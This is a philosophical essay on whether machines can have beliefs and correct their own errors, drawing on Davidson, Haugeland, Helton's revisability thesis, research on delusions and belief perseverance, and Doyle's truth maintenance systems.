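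Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the idea with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a wrong response, and the monkeys might develop a special reaction to such errors, an early version of "that's not true". A monkey alone could respond wrongly and suffer for it, but it would never get the idea of a mistake.

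The man with the coin was alone when he discovered his mistake. Davidson could reply that the man already had the concept of a false belief when he reached into his pocket, and that he must have got it from dealing with other people. But Davidson admitted that, although he had no idea how else anyone might get the concept, he didn't know how to show that this is the only way.

The philosopher Adina Roskies has raised two further difficulties. First, the triangle does not seem to require words, since two creatures could respond to an object and to each other by gestures or joint action. Second, to learn from its companion's response, a creature must already take the companion to be part of a world outside itself, and the idea of such a world is what triangulation was meant to explain.

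### What Davidson said about computers

Two of Davidson's 1990 essays, both in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), are about machines. *Turing's Test* discusses Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine thinks by having an interrogator exchange typed messages with it and with a person, both out of sight. Davidson allowed that sensible answers in good English would show that there was thought somewhere behind them, but the thought might be the programmer's. The interrogator cannot tell whether it is, because the test hides how the machine's words are connected with things in the world.

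He therefore wanted the interrogator to be able to watch the machine deal with its surroundings, though even this might not be enough. If a computer with a camera is programmed to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view, but has never learned anything from dogs, Davidson saw no reason to think that it means anything by the sentence. He used a case much like that of Jones and the schmorses. Someone who has only ever met *cogs*, which look just like dogs, makes a mistake when he calls a dog a "dog", because his past encounters with cogs have made the word apply to them.

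In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson asked what a person could lose and still be a thinker, and what a computer would have to gain to become one. He thought that a thinker needed no particular origin or material. He would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. The computers Davidson knew lacked nearly everything else that a believer believes and wants. A timetable computer could display that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it did not know this, because it did not know what a flight was or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Nor did a chess computer want to win. An ordinary desire competes with other desires and fades after repeated frustration, and the computer had no others. Davidson concluded that such machines had information and ends "represented in" them without having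 any beliefs or desires, though he saw no certain reason in principle why an artefact could not have them.

This bears on step 1, the claim that a computer's design and inputs fix its states. Like Searle, Davidson noted that a program handles symbols only by their shape, but he drew a weaker conclusion. Someone who knows the whole program can explain every mark the machine prints, but cannot learn from the program alone whether the marks mean anything to the machine, or what they mean. They might mean something to it, but to find out we would have to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's, which includes checking that it is broadly consistent. In Davidson's view, a woman can't believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti and also hold a great many beliefs that flatly contradict it, because we identify a belief partly by what follows from it. So he would not conclude that a machine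 has no beliefs merely because we can explain its output without mentioning any.

Davidson's complaint about the timetable has less force against a language model, which can also explain what a flight is and where Turin is. A language model has more trouble meeting his requirement of a history. A model trained only on text has never encountered a dog, though the people who wrote the text have. Davidson required only that a thought about squid trace back somehow to squid, and most people know about squid by hearsay. But he thought that in the basic cases a speaker must have dealt with the things themselves, and a text-only model has no such cases. A model that learned to control a robot among dogs and people would be much closer to what he had in mind.

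### Infants, monkeys and the concept of belief

The obvious objection to Davidson is that small children and animals seem to have beliefs without having any thoughts about belief. Roskies points out that much depends on what "the concept of belief" means. On what she calls the *robust* conception, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test. In a typical version, a child watches a puppet put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Somebody then moves the chocolate to a drawer. When asked where the puppet will look, children under about four usually say the drawer. Yet two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they have beliefs. So if the test measures whether someone has the concept of belief, some believers lack it.

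Some psychologists reply that the test demands too much skill with language or too much self-control, and that simpler tests show that infants understand false belief before they can talk. But if they are right, understanding false belief doesn't require language. Either way, one of Davidson's two main claims is false.

A Davidsonian should answer that Davidson meant a *deflationary* conception rather than the robust one, requiring only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. A two-year-old who looks under the bed and says "Not there!" has found that the world isn't as she took it to be, and it doesn't matter what she would say about a puppet. Roskies agrees that the deflationary conception fits Davidson's writing better.

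On that conception, though, infants and monkeys seem to qualify too. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, then showed them a second toy and put it there as well. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys. Roskies takes these reactions to be surprise. The infant must somehow represent the hidden toys, register that the scene doesn't match, and accept what it sees over what it expected. In her view, this is essentially recognising that beliefs can fail to match the world, and it plainly takes no language.

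Davidson's distinction between being surprised and being startled offers a reply. An infant's long look shows that something went against an expectation, but not that the infant now believes one of its earlier beliefs was false. This seems right as far as it goes, because a system needs very little to register a mismatch. Language model training is an example. If the model gave probability *p* to the fragment that came next, the *surprisal*, a term from information theory, is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit if *p* was one half and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. Training reduces this number by measuring how far the model's expectation failed and adjusting the model to fit the data better. Few people would say, on these grounds alone, that the program had discovered a false belief of its own.

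But this reply creates another problem for Davidson. If mismatch signals are not surprise, then a creature without the concept of belief could use them very successfully to keep its expectations in line with the world. Wynn's infants may be such creatures. Davidson has to say that they don't believe there are two toys behind the screen. His only reason is that believers must be open to real surprise, a claim he gave no argument for.

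Davidson considered a harder case, imagined by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who grows up alone and without language. He heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it flat, but fails. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then he has beliefs and has reflected on them. But if reflection requires language, then Arthur can't be surprised, whatever he does. It seems better to give up the language requirement, for which Davidson had no proof, than to insist that Arthur was merely startled.

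Roskies also considers an intermediate conception, on which a believer must be able to ascribe mental states to itself or to others. In some experiments, low-ranking primates went for food only when a dominant animal could not see it, so keeping track of what others see apparently doesn't require language. Ascribing *beliefs* to others may require it, which she regards as an open empirical question. But a belief about a belief is itself a belief, which suggests that a creature can have beliefs before it can ascribe any. Davidson would deny that either comes first, because he held that the attitudes come only as a set, which a child acquires gradually, with no sharp point at which thinking begins. His position is consistent, but it offers no argument to someone who doubts that the set must include beliefs about beliefs.

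### Correcting a monkey and correcting a bathtub

*Can There be Thought Without Words?* (Couto, 2022) draws a better defence from Davidson's later essays, which rely less on surprise. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults then seem to correct them, so that the young ones improve. This looks like a simple awareness of error. Davidson answered that correcting behaviour doesn't in itself teach anyone that the behaviour was *incorrect*. He compared toilet training a dog or a child to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow, which makes the bathtub work better without giving it the idea that it did something wrong.

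This distinction matters for machines because engineers correct programs all the time, and a corrected program may work better without understanding that it was wrong. It is hard to say what more a creature would have to do. Couto answers that it must be able to act for a reason, which involves knowing what rule it is following and being able to do otherwise. She adds that behaviour without speech can never show whether a creature has this ability. She therefore reads Davidson as a sceptic who held only that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks.

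If Couto is right, Davidson's view doesn't support the argument from error, because a thing could have beliefs even if we can't confirm that it does. Her reading has some support, since in an earlier essay Davidson called the link between thought and speech a proposal that we need not accept. But her reading fits *Rational Animals* badly. There he says that the observer who ascribes beliefs to the missile "would be wrong", and that we can go on explaining speechless creatures by their beliefs while recognising that they don't actually have any. Both claims are about whether a thing has beliefs, which goes well beyond whether we can confirm that it does.

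### Sentences in a belief box

A programmer might think Davidson's condition is easy to meet. If Fodor's account of belief is right and applies to computers too, a computer believes that the shop is open when "The shop is open" is stored in the right part of its memory, which philosophers call the *belief box*. Adding "I believe that the shop is open" to the box would then give the computer a belief about that belief.

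Goldberg (1997), in *The Very Idea of Computer Self-Knowledge and Self-Deception*, argues that such a computer has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. He claims that common sense constrains what can count as having a belief, and that sentences in a box fail to meet some of those constraints. This is clearest, he says, when we try to imagine the computer knowing its own mind or deceiving itself, but he thinks the conclusion holds generally.

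An example that isn't Goldberg's may show why these two cases are awkward. Davidson observed that people normally know what they believe without observation or evidence. A computer that searches its box and reports what it finds is more like a librarian checking the shelves. Suppose the box contains both "The business is failing" and "I do not believe that the business is failing". In a computer, this looks like a filing error. A man in the corresponding state leaves his bills unopened, changes the subject when his wife mentions money, and sincerely says that all is well. We call him self-deceived because he has a motive for not facing what he partly knows, and adding another sentence to the box would not give the computer such a motive.

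A defender of the belief box could reply that this computer has too little in it. It might have motives too if it had enough desires and they were linked to what it stores and reports. The argument may also exclude people. If Fodor was right about human beliefs, then either people fail the commonsense constraints or a box with the right surroundings can meet them. The argument may therefore count more against belief boxes than against computers. Goldberg limits his claim to computers whose beliefs would be sentences in a box. Nobody has put a list of believed sentences into a language model's weights, so it isn't obvious that the argument applies to such a model.

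Goldberg concludes that we must either keep the ordinary notion of belief and stop saying that computers have beliefs, or keep saying so and revise the notion. McCarthy had already chosen to revise it when he ascribed beliefs to thermostats.

### Haugeland on taking responsibility

A computer could have the concept of a mistake and still not care whether it made any. John Haugeland thought that caring was essential. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he gave his reason: a state can be about something only if there is a difference between getting that thing right and getting it wrong, and only if the difference depends on the thing itself. If nothing could count as failure, calling something a success would be meaningless. In *Authentic intentionality* (2002), he had taken it as certain that thinking presupposes aboutness, so if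 thinking is computation, computation presupposes it too. On this view, calling the mind a computer doesn't by itself explain how thoughts come to be about things.

His main example is science. Scientists have skilled ways of making observations, and their theories rule out some of the results they might observe, so a theory that survives has passed a test it could have failed. Astrologers don't risk failure in this way. But a conflict between theory and observation does nothing unless somebody gives a damn about it, as Haugeland put it, and works to resolve it. He called this *ordinary responsibility*. Sometimes the conflict remains even after great effort, and scientists must then face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. This takes a more profound responsibility, which he connected with what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called authenticity.

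The history of astronomy has good examples of both, though they are not Haugeland's. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet close to the sun. There wasn't one, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, whereas people with only ordinary responsibility might have kept looking for the planet.

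This requires far more of a thinker than Davidson did. The man with the coin had to give up one belief because of what he saw, and none of his other beliefs were at stake. Most people never have to abandon a scientific theory, and Haugeland said only that the deeper responsibility must exist "at least sometimes and in some people". Presumably a child can have beliefs about her shoes because some people in her community have this responsibility. But if she can rely on others in this way, we need a reason why a machine that took part in the same community could not.

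Haugeland's reason is that people can choose not to follow rules and computers cannot. In one sense everything follows rules, as the moon does in orbiting the earth, but computers reliably follow whatever rules we write for them. People do too, up to a point. A secure operating system may block another program, but the machine must run whichever well-formed program has the highest priority. Haugeland rejected as "absurd, and even vile" the suggestion that a person who refuses an order out of love or conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule. He said that to take responsibility is to stand up and decide who one is, and that he was "quite confident that computational machines are incapable of it."

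Only the point about priority is an argument, and it doesn't establish much. A processor can't refuse its program, but that doesn't settle whether a complete system of processor, program and stored information could give up a theory because the evidence had gone against it. Haugeland relies on the same distinction earlier in the interview. He dismisses Searle's Chinese room because Searle looks for understanding in the processor, when the hope was always that the whole system would understand. Similarly, a person's neurons can't refuse to fire when conditions make them fire, yet the person can still refuse an order. Haugeland also doesn't explain why someone who can't defy an order for reasons of conscience must also be unable to abandon a theory because of the evidence. In this interview, at least, he asserts but doesn't show that machines are incapable of responsibility.

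According to a reply from computational neuroscience, which studies the brain as a system that processes information, responsibility and computation may not be opposed. Haugeland holds that thinking about a kind of object depends on being committed to standards for what can count as such an object. According to the reply, these standards reflect statistical patterns in the surroundings in which the brain's sensory systems evolved and develop. One objection is that a system can be tuned to a pattern without being committed to a standard. To address this, the reply adds a notion of "florid, self-conscious representing", roughly the kind in which someone knows that she is representing something.

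Human vision shows why the addition is needed. It tends to assume that light comes from above, so a shaded disc on a flat page can look like a bump. The assumption suits a world lit by the sun. But a woman who knows that the page is flat still sees the bump, so her visual system keeps its standard even when the standard fails. She can say that her eyes are misleading her, and Haugeland would want to know what enables her to do so. If the answer is further computation by her brain, then the fact that a machine computes doesn't by itself make it incapable of responsibility.

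## Must a belief be open to revision?

Davidson thought a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and Haugeland thought it must care whether they are. On Grace Helton's more modest view, the *revisability thesis*, a believer must be able to give up its beliefs, or at least hold them less firmly, when the evidence goes against them, but it needs no thoughts about those beliefs. This supports the part of step 3 about changing a belief, but not the part about recognising a mistake.

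### From "ought" to "can"

Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues as follows:

1. Anyone who believes something, and has strong enough evidence against it that nothing else undercuts, has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a state can revise it, given the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
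3. So anyone who has a belief and such evidence against it can revise the belief, given those mechanisms and skills.

If someone can't revise a state in this way, it isn't a belief.

People have a rational obligation to revise a belief when the evidence goes against it. If you believe there is fruit on the kitchen table and then see that there is none, you should stop believing it. Other obligations can outweigh this one. A mother who sees security footage of her daughter shoplifting may owe it to the girl to believe her denial, but the footage still gives the mother a rational obligation to change her mind.

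The link between "ought" and "can" is more familiar from morality, where nobody has a duty to leap a mile-wide chasm to save a child. Helton thinks there are similar limits on what reason requires. When a Chinese text shows that you have misunderstood something, you may have to revise your belief if you can read Chinese, but not if you can't. Because someone might say that a person who can't read the text lacks the evidence, Helton adds the case of a woman in the middle of a long proof. The woman has everything she needs to draw the next conclusion, but she can't hold any more in her head. It seems wrong to say that reason requires her to draw it.

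A common objection is that we can't have obligations about our beliefs because we can't choose them. Helton answers that we also seem to have obligations about our emotions. If a friend hurts you and feels no remorse, you may blame her for that, even if she convincingly acts sorry. Yet probably no one can feel remorse or gratitude at will. On Helton's account, we can blame people for what reflects on their character, whether or not they chose it. A belief held against the evidence can show that someone cares too little about the truth.

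### What "can" covers

The ability to revise a belief needn't be voluntary. People can fall asleep and recognise a friend's voice, but they don't do either by deciding to. The thesis also doesn't require a strong inclination to revise. A person may cling to a belief for years and still be able to give it up.

Helton judges whether a person is able to revise a belief by her present mechanisms and skills, even if her present thoughts and feelings keep her from using them. Suppose a juror dislikes the defendant so much that he notices only the incriminating evidence, and he can't stop believing the man guilty while the dislike lasts. He is still able to revise the belief in this sense, because he would do so if the dislike went away. The philosopher Sharon Ryan had described someone who ought to revise a belief but can't, because he is too fond of a friend to believe that she is a thief. Helton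 replies that affection is a mental state and doesn't take away any mechanism or skill.

In *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of the argument, Helton compares such cases to a glass wrapped in thick padding. The padding keeps the glass from breaking but doesn't make it any less fragile. Philosophers say the padding *masks* the fragility. Strong emotion or inattention can similarly mask an ability to revise a belief.

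A belief may also go unrevised because nothing ever challenges it. Someone who thinks that Missoula is the capital of Montana may never hear otherwise, but she still has a belief if she would change her mind on learning that the capital is Helena. There may be no possible evidence against some views, such as the view that nothing is both round and square. Helton counts such views as beliefs because their holders never fail to respond to evidence against them.

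All this makes the requirement quite weak. A reader of the earlier version imagined someone who thinks that swans are white by definition and that Australia has no native swans. Pictures of black Australian birds won't change his mind, because he won't accept that they are swans. Helton answered that he can't use the pictures as evidence until he gives up the definition, so to test his view about Australia we have to imagine him without that definition. The reader pointed out that this makes the test even easier to pass. Even the most committed believer in God would presumably be open to changing his mind if enough of his other beliefs were different.

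### Sheryl's market day

Some states would fail even this test. Helton imagines Sheryl, who learns from good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this view, though the rest of her mind works normally. The market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers, her friends tell her repeatedly, and she wanders into the market one Sunday. Yet every Friday she turns up at the usual spot with her bags and shopping list, and tells anyone who asks that the market is on Fridays.

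Helton denies that Sheryl has a false belief, though most people would say Sheryl does. She says Sheryl's state must be something else, such as a supposition, a thought she merely entertains, or a pretence. She argues that none of the usual signs of belief guarantees that a person has the belief. A self-deceived husband can sincerely assert that his partner is faithful while believing the opposite. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence without believing it, and a geometry student can reason from the supposition that some triangle has four sides without believing that either.

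Sheryl shows all these signs at once, so Helton looks for a state that does the same without being a belief. She finds it in a novel about Carolyn, a teenager who says her uncle is a vampire, acts accordingly and draws conclusions from it. Carolyn eventually tells a therapist that her uncle has been molesting her. Helton thinks the vampire story is a pretence, because Carolyn keeps it up to cope with what she really believes about him, and it would be very odd for one belief to depend on another that contradicts it.

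This may be right about Carolyn, but the reason doesn't apply to Sheryl, who has no underlying belief that the market is on Sundays and no painful truth to avoid. The other labels don't fit her well either. As Helton says elsewhere, we tend to drop a supposition when it has served its purpose, but Sheryl's view serves no such purpose and persists. The case that she doesn't believe the market is on Fridays therefore rests almost entirely on the two premises. Someone who finds it obvious that she does believe it can reasonably conclude that one of them is false.

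### Twins, bets and a dog called Ireland

The philosopher Michael Bishop raised several problems for the earlier version. In one, Sheryl has a physical twin with the same lesion who happens never to come across a flyer or a helpful friend. That version seemed to imply that the twin has a belief and Sheryl doesn't, even while the two are exactly alike, before Sheryl sees any evidence. Helton answered by tightening the condition so that neither twin has a belief. A view is now revisable only if its holder would revise it in circumstances where she had evidence against it, much as a glass that nobody ever hits is fragile if it would break when hit.

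Bishop then imagined a gambler who believes two claims, sees that a third follows from them, and bets on all three. The third is so complicated that he can keep it in mind but can't revise it. His younger, sharper sister makes the same bets and could revise all three claims. On the revisability thesis, she believes all three and he believes only two, though they bet for what look like the same reasons. Helton agreed with this result. She said that the gambler *accepts* the third claim without believing it, and that acceptance, a broader attitude that includes belief, explains both siblings' bets.

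Bishop noticed a problem with that answer. If acceptance explains what people do, then calling one of their acceptances a belief adds nothing to the explanation. Helton agreed, and said that belief instead explains why some acceptances respond to evidence when others don't. Bishop suggested, half seriously, that she might have found an argument that there are no beliefs.

He also asked how much effort "can" allows. Suppose a sportswriter could discover a mistake in his mathematical views in twenty seconds, or in three hours, or only by giving up his family and career for a decade. If we count anything the laws of nature permit, a view that was a belief last year may stop being one this year merely because he no longer has enough time to check it. Helton accepted that there may sometimes be no definite answer about whether a state is a belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, wondered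 whether such a weak requirement had much practical interest. Helton replied that a state can meet it even if it changes "at a turtle pace".

Neil Van Leeuwen agreed with much of Helton's conclusion but distrusted how she reached it. He gave the example of a couple who say their dog Ireland ought to come when they call. Even if "ought" implies "can", they shouldn't conclude from this that Ireland can come, because she may be deaf, and then they would be wrong about what she ought to do. Similarly, he said, we should find out which of our mental states respond to evidence before deciding what we ought to do about them.

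Helton replied that she does look at the facts. If people could revise few or none of their states, she would give up the thesis, because she is more certain that people have many beliefs than of any theory of belief. She treats a similar argument the same way. On that argument, people ought to form beliefs only on good evidence, and so must be able to. But some psychologists think that people automatically believe nearly everything they consider, at least at first. If this made people unable to form beliefs only on good evidence, she would conclude that they had no such obligation, rather than that they had no beliefs.

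This reply is sensible, but it means Helton has set the standard low enough for people to meet. Anyone who uses that standard against machines must set it no higher for them.

### Elvis and the leap of faith

Van Leeuwen thinks that many religious convictions differ in kind from ordinary factual beliefs. He imagines two women in September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley died. Sam missed the news and plans to look up his concert dates. Terry heard it, rejected it, and has built a shrine to the living Elvis. Sam would change her mind on seeing a newspaper, whether she liked it or not. More evidence might only strengthen Terry's conviction, and Van Leeuwen thinks that giving it up would be more like a choice.

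He calls Terry's state a *religious credence*. Helton's test is less strict because it doesn't require the revision to be voluntary. She holds that if someone accepts God's existence through a leap of faith and no evidence could change that, the acceptance isn't a belief, even if it gets them to church every Sunday. But she isn't convinced that any such states exist. A reader pointed out that people do lose their faith, for instance after the death of a child. The parents might conclude that a loving God would not have allowed the death, which could be a response to evidence, or grief might have made prayer unbearable. Only the first would be revision in Helton's sense, and even the parents may find it hard to say which happened.

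### The impostor and the woman who said she was dead

Delusions are a harder test, since the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines them partly by their resistance to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes them as symptoms of disorders such as schizophrenia and dementia. In Capgras delusion, a patient claims that an impostor has replaced someone close, often a spouse. In Cotard delusion, patients say that they are dead. Another patient insisted that his own hand was his doctor's. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so a man with three arms must have three hands.

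Some philosophers conclude that delusions aren't beliefs because delusions don't respond to evidence and beliefs must. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs, so beliefs needn't respond to evidence. If she is right, a belief doesn't have to be open to revision.

There is a good case for calling delusions beliefs. Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, notes that people use their delusions in reasoning, though they sometimes act in ways that don't fit them. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that we often need to appeal to delusions to explain what patients do. In one review of 260 people with Capgras delusion, 18% had attacked the person they took for an impostor. Flores also finds no clear boundary between delusions and the stubborn beliefs of people with no diagnosis, such as the belief that leading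 Democrats run a paedophile ring.

Flores rejects both sides' premise that delusions don't respond to evidence. She argues that patients have the ability to respond rationally but that something usually masks it, such as strange experiences, a strong wish to keep the delusion, or habits of reasoning. A woman who can run ten kilometres in under forty minutes may do so only when she is rested, uninjured and trying hard. Similarly, a patient may rarely be in the right condition to use her ability to respond to evidence.

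Some of Flores's evidence comes from how patients deal with objections. A woman known as J.K. said she was dead, but told her doctors, when they asked, that she could feel her heart beating. She agreed that other dead people wouldn't feel theirs, and decided that her own case was unique. So she recognized that her heartbeat was evidence against her belief, even though she explained it away. Other patients avoid such evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang recalled that while she had Cotard delusion, she avoided signs that she was alive because they suggested that she was mad. Flores argues that people would have no reason to avoid evidence that could not change their minds.

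Her best case is a patient called L.U., who also said she was dead. When asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, L.U. said that her grandmother's eyes had been closed and that she had not moved. L.U. admitted that she was moving and talking, and then became less sure that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. A man with Capgras delusion gave a similar account of his recovery. The woman he had taken for an impostor knew about events from forty years earlier, and he worked out that she must have been Mary all along.

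A series of studies led by Todd Woodward seems to count against Flores. People with schizophrenia changed their strongly held beliefs less than others did when given contrary evidence, even when those beliefs had nothing to do with their delusions. But they did change them somewhat, and in other experiments they overreacted to such evidence. Flores suggests that they find more alternative explanations plausible, so the evidence looks weaker to them than it does to most people.

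Flores also argues that most delusions eventually lift, and that patients are unlikely to have lost the ability to respond to evidence and then regained it. This is less convincing, because people can lose abilities through illness and get them back, as some stroke patients recover their speech. L.U.'s case is better evidence because her doubts began while she was discussing the facts. Flores also cites cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients examine the evidence for their delusions and some abandon them. This makes it likely that many delusions are revisable, though it is harder to show that they all are, particularly those that come with degenerative brain disease and may never lift.

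It is also hard to decide what counts as a mask. Helton holds a person's mechanisms fixed, while Flores lets us imagine a patient without her cognitive biases. But a lasting bias against unwelcome evidence looks rather like a mechanism. If it is one, a patient who would change her mind only without the bias lacks the ability to do so in Helton's sense. If it is a mask, someone could call Sheryl's lesion a mask too, and then even Sheryl would have a belief about the market. A psychological ability is harder to tell apart from what interferes with it than a glass is from its padding.

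### "I have hands"

Ordinary people also have certainties they hardly know how to doubt. The philosopher G. E. Moore offered his two hands as proof of a world outside the mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in normal circumstances "I have hands" is not something we have found evidence for. He compared such certainties to the hinges of a door, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. If I doubted that I had hands, it would be unclear why I should trust my eyes to check.

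Even so, the certainty that one has hands seems to pass Helton's test. A man who woke in hospital after an accident, saw bandaged stumps and heard the surgeon's explanation would eventually stop thinking that he had hands. It is harder to say what could count against the certainty that there is a physical world, since any evidence would seem to come from that world. If nothing could, that certainty still counts as a belief under Helton's rule about round squares.

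Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, suggests treating completely rigid states as hinge certainties rather than beliefs. The two views may therefore differ on whether our firmest convictions are beliefs, though neither implies that we should be less sure of them.

### What happens when people learn they were wrong

Experiments show that people's beliefs can shift but can also be stubborn. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, then explained afterwards that they had assigned this feedback at random. The students who had been told they were doing well still rated their own ability higher than the others rated theirs, although they now knew that the scores meant nothing. This is called *belief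 perseverance*.

When the experimenters also explained how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it, the students generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves. So in that experiment, at least, the students were able to revise their beliefs but needed a better explanation to do so.

In related experiments, published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of news reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked questions such as why there had been so much smoke. Psychologists call this the *continued influence* of misinformation. Readers mentioned the paint or gas less often if the reports offered another cause, such as arson. It is not obvious what these readers believed.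 Perhaps they had given up the belief about the closet but not the conclusions they had drawn from it.

Helton relies on an experiment by Christina Schwind and colleagues (2012) about neuro-enhancement, the use of medicines to improve the abilities of people who aren't ill. Participants said how strongly they supported or opposed it, then saw short descriptions of eight arguments, four on each side, and chose one to read. Most chose an argument they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. In another version, the researchers encouraged participants to read an opposing argument, and their views became more moderate.

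She takes this to show that people can revise views they normally protect from challenge. That seems fair for views about neuro-enhancement, which few people have built their lives around. The result is weaker evidence about beliefs such as a parent's faith in a child or a patient's delusion. A shift in the average also doesn't show that every participant could change their mind.

### A requirement for people and machines

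Anyone who argues that machines lack beliefs because their states aren't open to revision has to say how much revisability belief requires. If a believer must actually change its mind whenever it gets good evidence against a belief, then the students had no beliefs about their talent for spotting suicide notes, J.K. didn't believe that she was dead, and Terry doesn't believe that Elvis is alive. Much of what we ordinarily call prejudice or wishful thinking would not be belief either. Helton rejects such a strict requirement because she wants a theory of belief that allows for bad beliefs.

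Under Helton's weaker requirement, it no longer matters that a computer's design fixes its states. To find out whether a person can revise a belief, we hold her psychological mechanisms fixed and ask what she would do if she had different evidence. Helton says we should test machines the same way, by holding the typical mechanisms of machine psychology fixed. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has marked a chair on its map of the room, detects nothing in that spot, and deletes the chair. Its design ensures that it does this, but also gives it the ability to revise the map, just as a woman's memory and eyesight give her the ability to notice that the chair has gone. Helton also doesn't require awareness of the change.

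Passing the revisability test isn't enough to show that the robot has beliefs. Revisability is only one condition on belief, and Helton allows that there may be others, such as guiding action or being available for many kinds of inference. But someone who says that the robot fails one of those other conditions has replaced the argument from error with a different argument.

Flores sets a somewhat higher standard. She says we need the concept of belief partly to pick out states that we can change by offering evidence, so a freak change isn't enough. The state must belong to a system that can respond rationally to evidence. Bees meet this standard, because they seem to keep a mental map of their surroundings and update it when another bee's dance tells them where to find pollen. Caterpillars that climb towards the light to find food don't meet it, because if someone puts a lamp at the foot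 of the tree, they climb down and starve. McCarthy's thermostat, with a lamp beside its sensor, is much like the caterpillar, while the robot vacuum cleaner seems more like the bee.

Saying that machines learn only by association may not be enough to exclude them. Flores argues that purely associative learning doesn't respond to evidence, because it takes repeated experience, whereas a single piece of evidence can be enough to change a belief. But the robot deletes the chair after just one clear path. In the discussion of an earlier version of Helton's paper, a reader also objected that sufficiently sophisticated associative systems can reason. Helton conceded that her appeal to the distinction between association and reasoning was a placeholder for whatever difference turns out to matter.

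A better argument that machines have no beliefs would start from obligation. Helton says we can blame people for irrational beliefs because those beliefs show how much they care about the truth. If a machine cares about nothing, as Haugeland thought, perhaps it has no rational obligations and therefore no beliefs. This argument would not depend on the machine having a fixed design, but it would also imply that bees, and probably dogs and infants, have no beliefs. Flores rejects Helton's argument for this reason. She thinks animals have beliefs that we can assess as more or less rational, though animals have no obligation to revise them.

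Some machines would fail the weaker requirement, including any program that stores a fact and cannot change it. We have to test whether a language model can revise what it seems to believe. A machine that fails this requirement could still be wrong, just as Sheryl is wrong every Friday when she arrives expecting a market and there is none.

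## Can a program correct its own errors if its design fixes what it does?

The second step of the argument from error moves from "fixed by design" to "cannot correct itself". A robot vacuum cleaner that deletes a missing chair from its map is a counterexample, though a modest one, because it only replaces an old reading with a new one. Since the 1970s, programs have also met a stricter standard that someone might set for real correction. When their conclusions conflict, they work out which one is at fault and give up whatever depended on it, as a person would.

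The mistake in the second step is to confuse a fixed state with a fixed rule for changing states. A printed station timetable shows the 8:30 to London whether or not the train is running. The electronic board above it follows a rule that its programmers settled years ago, yet the 8:30 disappears from it when the control room cancels the train. The board's design fixes how the display depends on incoming reports, but not what it shows at any given time. So a computer's design and inputs can together determine its states, and those states can still change when the evidence does. To show that a computer can't correct itself, one would have to show that no fixed rule can make the changes depend on reasons.

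### A bird that turns out to be a penguin

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program called a *truth maintenance system*, which stores the reasons for each conclusion that another program draws. Doyle later explained that when something changes, such a system uses these records to trace the consequences.

Every entry in the system is either "in", meaning that the system currently accepts it, or "out". A stored reason, or *justification*, lists other entries that must be in and sometimes entries that must be out. An entry is in as long as at least one of its justifications holds.

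Suppose a zoo plans its enclosures with such a program, and a keeper types in that Pip is a bird. The program's rules then produce three conclusions:

- "Pip has feathers" is in, because "Pip is a bird" is in.
- "Pip can fly" is in, because "Pip is a bird" is in and "Pip is an unusual bird" is out.
- "Pip's enclosure needs a roof" is in, because "Pip can fly" is in.

The keeper now adds that Pip is a penguin, and another rule yields "Pip cannot fly". The system marks the contradiction and traces the justifications back from both entries to find an assumption, which is an entry that is in only because some other entry is out. It finds that "Pip can fly" depended on there being nothing unusual about Pip. So it puts "Pip is an unusual bird" in, with the justification that Pip is a bird and a penguin. "Pip can fly" has now lost its only justification and goes out. The entry about the roof also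 goes out, while the entry about feathers stays in.

The system can also use its records to reverse these changes. If the keeper misread the label and Pip is a puffin, "Pip is a penguin" goes out, and so does the reason for thinking Pip unusual. The beliefs about flying and the roof then come back in without anyone having to enter them again.

The design determines each of these steps, yet the program gave up "Pip can fly" because of a reason against it. If the keeper had typed "puffin" the first time, the program would have kept the conclusion. The program also detected that something was wrong by a standard it applies to its own entries, which is that they must not contradict each other.

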